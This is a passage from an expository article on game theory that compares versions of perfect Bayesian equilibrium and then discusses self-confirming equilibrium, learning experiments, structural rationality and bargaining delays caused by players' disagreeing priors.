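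Their main example has three firms. A firm that invests earns the number of firms investing minus 3/2, and a firm that doesn't invest earns nothing. Firms A and B choose at the same time, and firm C sees only B's choice before making its own. In equilibrium all three invest. Suppose C sees that B has not invested. C then earns 1/2 by investing if A has invested and −1/2 if not, so C invests only if it thinks the probability that A has invested is at least 1/2.

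With independent trembles, C would remain certain that A has invested, just as player 3 remained certain of *a* in the game with Stop and Go. Under Merotto and Wolitzky's concept, C can suspect a shock that affected both firms, so C may decline to invest.

They also show how to check the concept without writing out a whole system. As with lexicographic beliefs, players work down an ordered list of theories. The rank of each position in the tree is the number of theories that have to fail before anyone considers it, and its weight is its probability under the theory that then applies.

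Each position has only one rank and one weight, so players 2 and 3 must give L the same probability in the side-bet game. "Out, sign, sign" is not an equilibrium.

Merotto and Wolitzky also define a version in which each player has a separate system, and "Out, sign, sign" is again an equilibrium in that version. They write that the assumption of common beliefs "plays only a minor role" in their analysis, and most of their results carry over without it. In the side-bet game, however, the assumption determines whether "Out, sign, sign" is an equilibrium.

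Requiring "Bayes' rule where possible" can also make players' beliefs agree. George Mailath's "almost perfect Bayesian equilibrium" applies the rule from one information set to any later one that play can reach from it, even if a different player moves there. To draw the side-bet game as a tree, we have to put one of the signing decisions first. Suppose player 2 decides first and gives L probability 0.9. Player 3's information set then follows player 2's, so Bayes' rule requires player 3 to give L probability 0.9 too.

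This treats player 2's belief as player 3's prior, although player 3 never held it. Someone who rejects the Harsanyi doctrine off the path could object to this step while still accepting Bayes' rule for each player.

### Bonanno's plausibility orders

Bonanno's definition, which applies to all finite games, takes its idea from the theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It begins with a plausibility order, a ranking of all positions in the tree from most to least plausible. An assessment fits the order if:

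- an action leads to an equally plausible position exactly when the strategy gives it positive probability, and to a less plausible one otherwise;
- a player gives a position positive probability exactly when no position in the same information set is more plausible.

All players share one plausibility order, so player 2 can't be certain of L while player 3 is certain of R. L would then have to be both more and less plausible than R. But the order doesn't fix probabilities, so player 2 can assign L probability 0.9 while player 3 assigns it 0.1. Both players think both moves possible, which fits an order in which L and R are equally plausible.

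Bonanno therefore adds a requirement he calls Bayesian consistency. For each level of plausibility, there must be one probability distribution that is consistent with the strategies and generates the beliefs at that level by conditioning. In the side-bet game, the distribution for the level of L and R determines both players' beliefs, so those beliefs must be equal. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (Bonanno, 2014) also identifies the further conditions under which such an equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium.

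Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) built on this definition in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. They wanted an algorithm for arbitrary two-player games, and considered the consistency condition of sequential equilibrium hard to verify and Fudenberg and Tirole's definition too limited in scope. They started from counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method that repeatedly shifts each choice towards the actions that would have earned more, and adapted it to also maintain beliefs that fit a plausibility order. They proved that the method works for two-player zero-sum games and tested it on other two-player games.

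Konicki and colleagues, however, use a weaker definition, which requires a plausibility order but applies Bayes' rule only at information sets that the strategies reach. If we extended this definition to three players, "Out, sign, sign" would be an equilibrium with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, but not with beliefs of 1 and 0. The difference matters less in the two-player games they study, because each player knows their own moves, so both can be uncertain about the same move only if it is a chance move.

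### Comparing the concepts

The side-bet game tests whether a concept makes different players agree, and the investment game tests whether it makes one player treat other players' mistakes as independent. The table gives the results, with sequential equilibrium for comparison. The row for Fudenberg and Tirole refers to their extension to general games, which combines a common system with the no-signaling condition.

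| Concept | Conditions on one player's beliefs | Link between players off the path | Can players 2 and 3 disagree about L? | Can firm C doubt that A invested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Bayes' rule on the path | None | Yes | Yes |
| Plain | Independent updating from one information set to the next | None | Yes | No |
| Separate conditional probability systems | Chain rule | None | Yes | Yes |
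| Plausibility order, with Bayes' rule only on the path | Fit with the order | Same order | Yes, but only if both think the same moves possible | Yes |
| Almost | Bayes' rule from one information set to later ones | One player's belief carries over to the next player | No | Yes |
| Bonanno's full definition | Bayes' rule at each level of plausibility | Same order and distributions | No | Yes |
| Common conditional probability system | Chain rule | Same system | No | Yes |
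| Fudenberg and Tirole | Chain rule and no signaling | Same system | No | No |
| Sequential equilibrium | Independent trembles | Same trembles | No | No |

Plain consistency and a common system give opposite results in both games, so neither implies the other. Battigalli (1996) showed that even Fudenberg and Tirole's general conditions do not guarantee full independence, and that the effect of these conditions can depend on the order in which a modeler draws essentially simultaneous moves.

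Readers of applied work often can't tell which row a result depends on. Watson looked at ten articles on games of information and persuasion in five leading economics journals from 2022 and 2023. In his classification, one article did not formally define its version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and seven did not analyse the whole game, leaving open what players would believe after at least some unexpected moves.

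## Equilibria when players disagree about unreached parts of a game

Weak and plain perfect Bayesian equilibrium both allow players 2 and 3 to hold beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 about a move that neither expected. Someone who rejects the Harsanyi doctrine off the path will accept this disagreement but will still want to predict how people play. One starting point is that people who have played a game many times should know what usually happens in it, even if they disagree about what would happen otherwise.

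### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play. These beliefs are correct along the equilibrium path but may be wrong everywhere else. If people play such an equilibrium repeatedly, they never see anything that contradicts their beliefs.

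In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, including what they would do at positions that play never reaches. In the side-bet game, "Out, refuse, refuse" is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could get 3 by choosing L or R. But it is a self-confirming equilibrium if player 1 wrongly believes that players 2 and 3 would sign. Player 1 then expects 0 from L or R, so chooses Out for a payoff of 2 and never learns that the other two would refuse.

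Here the mistake changes the strategies but not the outcome, since "Out, sign, sign" is a Nash equilibrium and also ends with Out. With a different game, false beliefs can produce an outcome that no Nash equilibrium has. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss one that Fudenberg and Kreps devised. Player 1 either stays or passes the move to player 3. If player 1 stays, player 2 has the same choice. Player 3 learns that somebody passed, but not who, and chooses L or R. Suppose the payoffs to the first two players are:

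| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody passes, and player 3 chooses L | 3 | 0 |
| Somebody passes, and player 3 chooses R | 0 | 3 |

If player 1 expects player 3 to choose R and player 2 expects player 3 to choose L, both will stay. Player 3 then never chooses, so neither of them sees any evidence against their belief.

In a Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 would both have to expect player 3's actual strategy. Let *p* be the probability that player 3 would choose L. Player 1 is willing to stay only if 3*p* is at most 1, so *p* can be at most 1/3. Player 2 is willing to stay only if 3(1 − *p*) is at most 1, so *p* must be at least 2/3. No strategy for player 3 meets both conditions, so at least one of the other two would gain by passing.

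These are the same limits as for signing in the side-bet game. In that game, however, players 2 and 3 disagree about what player 1 has already done, and Nash equilibrium does not restrict such beliefs off the path. In the game with passing, players 1 and 2 disagree about what player 3 would do next, and Nash equilibrium rules out that kind of disagreement.

### When a self-confirming outcome is a Nash outcome

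The difference between the two games comes from who could cause the unexpected position. In the side-bet game, only player 1 can give players 2 and 3 a turn, so only player 1's fears keep them from getting one. We can turn "Out, refuse, refuse" into a Nash equilibrium by changing the plans of players 2 and 3 to what player 1 expects of them. The change doesn't affect their payoffs, because they never carry out these plans, and player 1 now has a correct reason to stay out.

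The same method works whenever the player at any unexpected information set can tell who deviated. We replace the plan at each such set with the one the possible deviator expects. With only two players this is always possible if they remember their own moves, since a surprise must come from the other player. But when player 3 gets the move in the game with passing, either of the others could have passed it, so player 3 would have to plan R to keep player 1 from deviating and L to keep player 2 from deviating.

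The method also requires each player to have unitary beliefs, meaning one set of beliefs that justifies everything the player does. This requirement can fail when people with different experiences take turns in the same role. Suppose half of the people in the role of player 1 choose Out because they fear the bet, while the other half choose L and find that nobody signs. The first group gets 2 and never learns that nobody signs, while the second gets 3. In a Nash equilibrium, player 1 could choose both Out and L with positive probability only if the two choices gave the same payoff.

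Finally, beliefs about different opponents have to be independent. Suppose players 2 and 3 each pick heads or tails, and player 1 can either stay out and get 5 or guess "both heads", "both tails" or "different sides". A correct guess of "different sides" pays 20, either of the other guesses pays 9 if correct, and a wrong guess pays nothing. If player 1 thinks that players 2 and 3 always match, and are equally likely to pick heads or tails, no guess has an expected payoff above 4.5, so player 1 stays out. But if players 2 and 3 choose independently, as they must in a Nash equilibrium, at least one guess is always worth more than 5. For example, if each picks heads half the time, "different sides" is worth 10.

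LSE's lecture slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)* give the theorem that every self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome if beliefs are unitary and independent and players can observe who deviated. Levine and Fudenberg had also claimed a more general result, with a form of consistency between players' beliefs in place of the condition about observing deviators. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved a corrected version with a stronger form of consistency. Self-confirming equilibria satisfy this stronger condition in games with observed deviators, so the result for these games still holds.

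*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) gives two other conditions, both about what players see after each round, that together make every self-confirming equilibrium a Nash equilibrium. The first is that players can work out their own payoffs, and the second is that what they learn about the others does not depend on their own actions. The game with passing violates the second condition, since player 1 finds out how player 3 replies only by passing.

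### Learning and experiments

A player who thinks a belief might be wrong can test it. Suppose player 1 in the game with passing thinks that player 3 either always chooses L, with probability 0.2, or always chooses R, with probability 0.8. Passing once gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0.6 instead of 1, a loss of 0.4. But if player 3 chooses L, player 1 can get 3 instead of 1 in every later round. This adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the expected payoff of each later round, so the test raises player 1's total expected payoff if there are at least two more rounds and player 1 values them as much as the present one.

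Self-confirming equilibrium fits players who care mostly about the current round, have few chances to test their beliefs about unreached parts of the game, or feel almost certain of those beliefs. In their survey *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) explain that when people see each other's complete strategies after every round, learning can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. In games with sequential moves, people see at most the actions that others took, so learning can also settle at other outcomes.

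Even a Nash outcome can depend on a false belief that leaves both players worse off. In an example from *Self Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique*, a peasant can eat some corn or plant it, and a dictator taxes the crop. Once the corn has grown, the dictator would like to take all of it, so the peasant eats the corn and gets 1, and the dictator gets 0. If the dictator could commit to a low tax, the peasant would plant and get 3, and the dictator would get 1. Now suppose the dictator can commit to a tax but thinks the peasant would eat the corn even if the tax were low. The dictator then has no reason to lower the tax, and the peasant's behaviour under the high tax seems to confirm the belief, although a single year of low taxes would refute it.

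Players 2 and 3 in the side-bet game can't run tests like these, because only player 1 can produce evidence about L and R.

### Why repeated play need not produce a common prior

Players can also have different beliefs about Nature's moves. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, examine Nash equilibrium with different priors, a solution that some economists use in such cases. In this equilibrium, players know each other's strategies but disagree about the probabilities of Nature's moves. Dekel and colleagues doubt that learning would often lead to it.

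In one example, Nature picks L or R with equal probability. One player sees the result and gets 1 for announcing it correctly and 0 otherwise, so always tells the truth. Two other players can each take a sure payoff of 3/4 or gamble. The first gambler gets 1 if the announcement is "L" and the second gets 1 if it is "R". The first gives L a prior probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Both know that the announcement is true, so each expects 0.9 from gambling, and both gamble.

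After hearing the announcements for many rounds, each gambler will have noticed that "L" comes up only half the time. Gambling is then worth 0.5 to each, so both take the sure 3/4. The original equilibrium can't last, because the evidence that shows the gamblers how the announcer behaves also shows them that their forecasts were wrong.

They still don't have to agree about Nature. The announcements could come out even in several ways:

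| Gambler | Probability of L | Chance of hearing "L" after L | Chance of hearing "L" after R | Overall chance of "L" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 5/9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | 4/9 | 0.5 |

Each gambler now believes that the announcer often lies, and nothing either of them hears will refute this. Repeated play therefore gives them a common forecast of the announcements, but not a common prior over what Nature does. They could rule out both accounts if they knew that lying costs the announcer money, but in this model players learn only from what they observe and needn't know each other's payoffs.

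The disagreement can even produce the behaviour that protects it. In another example, Nature has fixed one of two sets of payoffs, and neither player sees which:

| Choices | Payoff to each player in state 1 | Payoff to each player in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U and L | 1 | −1 |
| U and R | 0 | 0 |
| D and L | 0 | 0 |
| D and R | −1 | 1 |

The player who chooses between U and D is certain of state 1, where U is better whatever the other does. The player who chooses between L and R is certain of state 2, where R is always better. They play U and R and get 0 in either state, so neither learns anything even if they see each other's actions and their own payoffs. If both knew the state, each could get 1.

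Examples like this are special. If players observe Nature's move after each round, only correct beliefs can last. If they observe nothing, any beliefs can last, but so can many strategies, and there is no reason to expect a Nash equilibrium.

Dekel and colleagues also find it odd to require players to agree about each other's moves but not about Nature's. If we replace Nature with a player who is indifferent between all moves and chooses with the same probabilities, Nash equilibrium requires everyone to agree on those probabilities, although nothing else in the game has changed. Still, Dekel and colleagues think some situations are better modeled without a common prior, and accept that Nash equilibrium with different priors could make sense if players reached it by reasoning instead of experience. It is unclear how players would do this when a game has several equilibria.

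### Laboratory evidence

In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) tested whether people can get stuck with beliefs that they never check. In the experiment, 604 students played in pairs for 120 periods, with new random partners each period. In each pair, the sender was either Red or Blue with equal probability and chose In or Out. If the sender chose In, the receiver chose a square or a triangle without knowing the sender's colour.

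Red senders did better with In whatever the receiver chose. Blue senders did better with In only if the receiver would choose the square with probability above 10/13, or about 0.77. Receivers did better with the square if the chance of facing a Red sender was above 1/3. Half of the senders were Red and all of them should choose In, so receivers should choose the square, and Blue senders should then choose In too. This is the only Nash equilibrium. But the participants did not know each other's payoffs, and senders who chose Out did not find out what the receiver would have done.

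Fudenberg and Vespa compared two versions of a signalling game. In one, each sender drew a new colour every period, so every sender was sometimes Red, chose In, and learned how receivers replied. In the other, senders kept the same colour throughout, so a Blue sender who started with Out could keep choosing it and never learn that nearly all receivers had settled on the square.

About half of the permanently Blue senders settled on Out, compared with slightly more than 30% of senders in the Blue role when colours changed. Receivers chose the square more than 95% of the time towards the end, so senders who chose Out earned less on average than they could have. Almost all the Blue senders who settled on Out had gathered very little information. The two versions differed only in how senders got their colours, so the difference of about 20 percentage points supports the learning explanation.

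Feedback does not explain everything, though, since the theory predicts that nobody should choose Out and the rate was slightly above 30%. Fudenberg and Vespa point out that receivers did not always choose the square, so someone who dislikes risk might choose Out even with accurate beliefs. An additional experiment, in which a computer played one of the roles, suggested that some participants did this. We therefore can't tell from a sender's choice of Out alone whether the sender was cautious or had a false belief.

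Fudenberg and Vespa suggest that fixed colours resemble personal traits. For example, a worker might believe that employers in a better-paid industry she could move to discriminate against people with a trait she has. If she never applies, she will not find out whether they do. Colleagues without the trait may learn that these employers treat them well, but that gives them no evidence about how the employers would treat her.

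### Using bets to find out off-path beliefs

Economists often infer which events people think more likely from the bets they choose. This is harder for events that follow a move nobody makes. Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, illustrates the problem with a game between Ann and Bob. Ann can choose Out, which gives each of them 2, or In. After In, Ann and Bob each choose B or S at the same time. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

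In one equilibrium, Ann chooses Out because she expects that both would choose S after In. An experimenter might want to check that Ann expects S from Bob and that Bob would expect S from Ann. But if Ann chooses Out, no bet about either choice can pay. An ordinary expected-payoff maximiser who is certain of Out values all such bets at 0 and has no reason to pick one over another.

Siniscalchi's solution is a new standard of rationality. A perturbation of a player's beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions that each give positive probability to every one of the player's information sets, and whose conditional probabilities at those sets converge to the player's beliefs. A strategy is structurally rational if, for some perturbation, it maximizes the player's expected payoff at the start of the game under every distribution in the sequence.

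Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will choose Out, but would give S probability 0.9 if she chose In. The experimenter offers him a choice between 1 unit if Ann chooses In and then S, and a fixed 0.8 units if she chooses In. If In has a tiny probability *e*, the first option is worth about 0.9*e* and the second 0.8*e*, so a structurally rational Bob takes the first. By varying the fixed amount, the experimenter can find the amount at which Bob switches, 0.9.

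In Siniscalchi's design, each player reports a complete plan for the game and chooses a bet. The experimenter then picks one player at random and plays the game against that player, following the plans the others reported. The chosen player is equally likely to receive the payoff from this play, the result of the bet, or a small bonus for having followed the reported plan. The others receive a fixed amount. Because only the chosen player's decisions affect their own prize, nobody can gain by using a bet or a report to influence the others.

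The experimenter settles each bet using the other players' reported plans. Bob reports what he would do after In, so Ann can win or lose her bet about him even if she chooses Out. But if Ann reports Out, Bob's bet about what she would do after In pays nothing, so his only reason to answer honestly is that she might, however improbably, have reported In.

The two kinds of disagreement in this section also differ in whether anyone would learn who was right. In the game with passing, player 3's report would show whether player 1 or player 2 was right. In the side-bet game, bets offered at the start could reveal that player 2 gives L probability 0.9 and player 3 gives it 0.1, but if player 1 reported Out, nobody would learn which of them was closer. Economists could use such bets to check whether people with the same information agree after surprises, as the Harsanyi doctrine implies. This check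 relies on structural rationality, because someone who doesn't care about events they give probability zero could pick any bet on them.

Structural rationality does not itself require players to agree. Like Selten's trembling-hand perfection, it treats every information set as possible, but each player can have a different perturbation, and even one player can use different perturbations to justify different strategies. Siniscalchi proves that any structurally rational strategy is optimal at every information set that the strategy allows play to reach.

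### Predictions from payoffs and rationality

Players who know each other's payoffs can narrow down what would happen off the path without having seen it. Dekel and colleagues' 1999 paper on payoff information adds this knowledge to self-confirming equilibrium. Every player knows the path of play and expects each other player to plan rationally for any information set that the other player's own strategy does not rule out. Players do not expect this of someone who has already deviated, because the deviation may mean that the person's payoffs are not what everyone thought.

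This excludes some outcomes of the game with passing. If R is better for player 3 no matter who passed, players 1 and 2 both expect R, and player 2 passes. If L is always better, player 1 passes. But if player 3's best choice depends on who passed, players 1 and 2 can both still stay. Player 1 may think player 3 would conclude that the player whose passing makes R the best reply had passed, while player 2 thinks player 3 would conclude that the other had. They then disagree about what player 3 would believe at an off-path information set. Sequential equilibrium rules this out because it gives player 3 one belief that everybody knows.

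Out also remains possible in the side-bet game, with player 1 expecting players 2 and 3 both to sign. Player 2 can rationally plan to sign if she assigns probability 0.9 to L, and player 3 can do so if he assigns it probability 0.1, so knowing their payoffs gives player 1 no reason to expect anything else. This concept requires each player's beliefs to come from trembles, as in Kreps and Wilson's consistency, but the trembles can differ between players.

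We could also drop the assumption that players know the path, and ask only what follows from rationality. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, considered players who have small doubts about each other's payoffs. They found that rationality then justifies first removing every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one for which another strategy is never worse and sometimes better, and then repeatedly removing strategies that are strictly dominated given those that remain. Several of their results are the same with or without a common prior about payoffs, because differences in players' beliefs about each other's strategies can have the same effects as differences in priors.

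Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, continues this work for sequential games, asking which predictions survive if we have slightly misjudged players' initial beliefs about payoffs, about each other's beliefs, and so on. Two players count as similar if their beliefs agree closely up to some high level, even if they differ completely beyond it. A prediction about a player is robust if it doesn't exclude any strategy that a sufficiently similar player would have to play.

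Earlier results were mostly negative because they assumed "richness", which roughly means that the players' doubts about payoffs can be of any kind. Any unexpected move could then be rational for a player with unusual payoffs, so the other players learn almost nothing from it, and no prediction stronger than basic rationality is robust. Wang instead lets the modeler decide which facts about payoffs the players never doubt. The prediction that players will look for a rational purpose behind surprising moves is then robust. Battigalli and Siniscalchi call this kind of reasoning strong belief in rationality.

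Wang also applies the method to two-player games in which each player chooses without knowing whether the other will see the choice. One robust prediction in these games keeps only two actions for each player: the action the player would pick if the other were sure to see it and respond, and the best reply to the opponent's corresponding action. So doubts about what others know can make a prediction more precise.

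In the side-bet game, every strategy survives both Dekel and Fudenberg's elimination and strong belief in rationality. Assuming that players are rational therefore rules out no strategies when they lack experience or a shared view of unexpected moves.

### Disagreement that is open from the start

In these games, players disagree about what would happen after an unexpected move. People may also disagree openly about something they know will happen soon, as in Yildiz's 2003 bargaining model. Two players can share a dollar if they agree how to divide it. In each round, chance picks one of them to make an offer, and if the other refuses, they go on to the next round. A dollar received one round later is worth only δ dollars today, and if the last offer is refused, both get nothing. Each player assigns a probability to being picked and knows the probability the other assigns, but these beliefs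 need not be consistent with a common prior.

Suppose there are two rounds. Whoever makes the last offer can keep the whole dollar, because refusing it would leave the other with nothing. If player 1 gives probability *p*₁ to being picked for the last offer, waiting is worth δ*p*₁ to player 1, and waiting is worth δ*p*₂ to player 2 in the same way. They can agree in the first round only if one dollar covers both amounts, so they delay if

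δ(*p*₁ + *p*₂) > 1

With a common prior, the two players' probabilities of making the last offer add up to 1, and they always agree at once. If each player instead thinks their own chance of making the last offer is 0.8, and δ is 0.9, they would together need 0.9 × 1.6 = $1.44 to settle now. That is more than the dollar they are dividing, so they wait, although both know that waiting shrinks the dollar's value by a tenth.

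It might seem that more rounds would give the two optimists more to disagree about. Yildiz proved that if players remain optimistic enough for a long enough future, they agree immediately. We can see why by continuing the example, with both players always giving themselves a 0.8 chance of being picked:

| Rounds left after this one | Total needed to settle now | Do they settle? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.44 | No |
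| 2 | $1.30 | No |
| 3 | $1.17 | No |
| 4 | $1.05 | No |
| 5 | $0.94 | Yes |
| 6 | $0.93 | Yes |

While the players can't settle, each extra round of waiting reduces the combined value of what they hope to get by a tenth. Once five rounds remain, that total has fallen below a dollar. The player who makes the offer then has to give the other almost as much as the other hopes to get by waiting, and gains only about 6 cents by being the one to offer. In earlier rounds, the players still disagree about who will make the next offer, but only 6 cents depends on it instead of a whole dollar, so the total they need to settle stays close to $0.93 however many rounds we add. In this example, players facing two to five rounds wait for the last one, and players facing six or more settle in the first.
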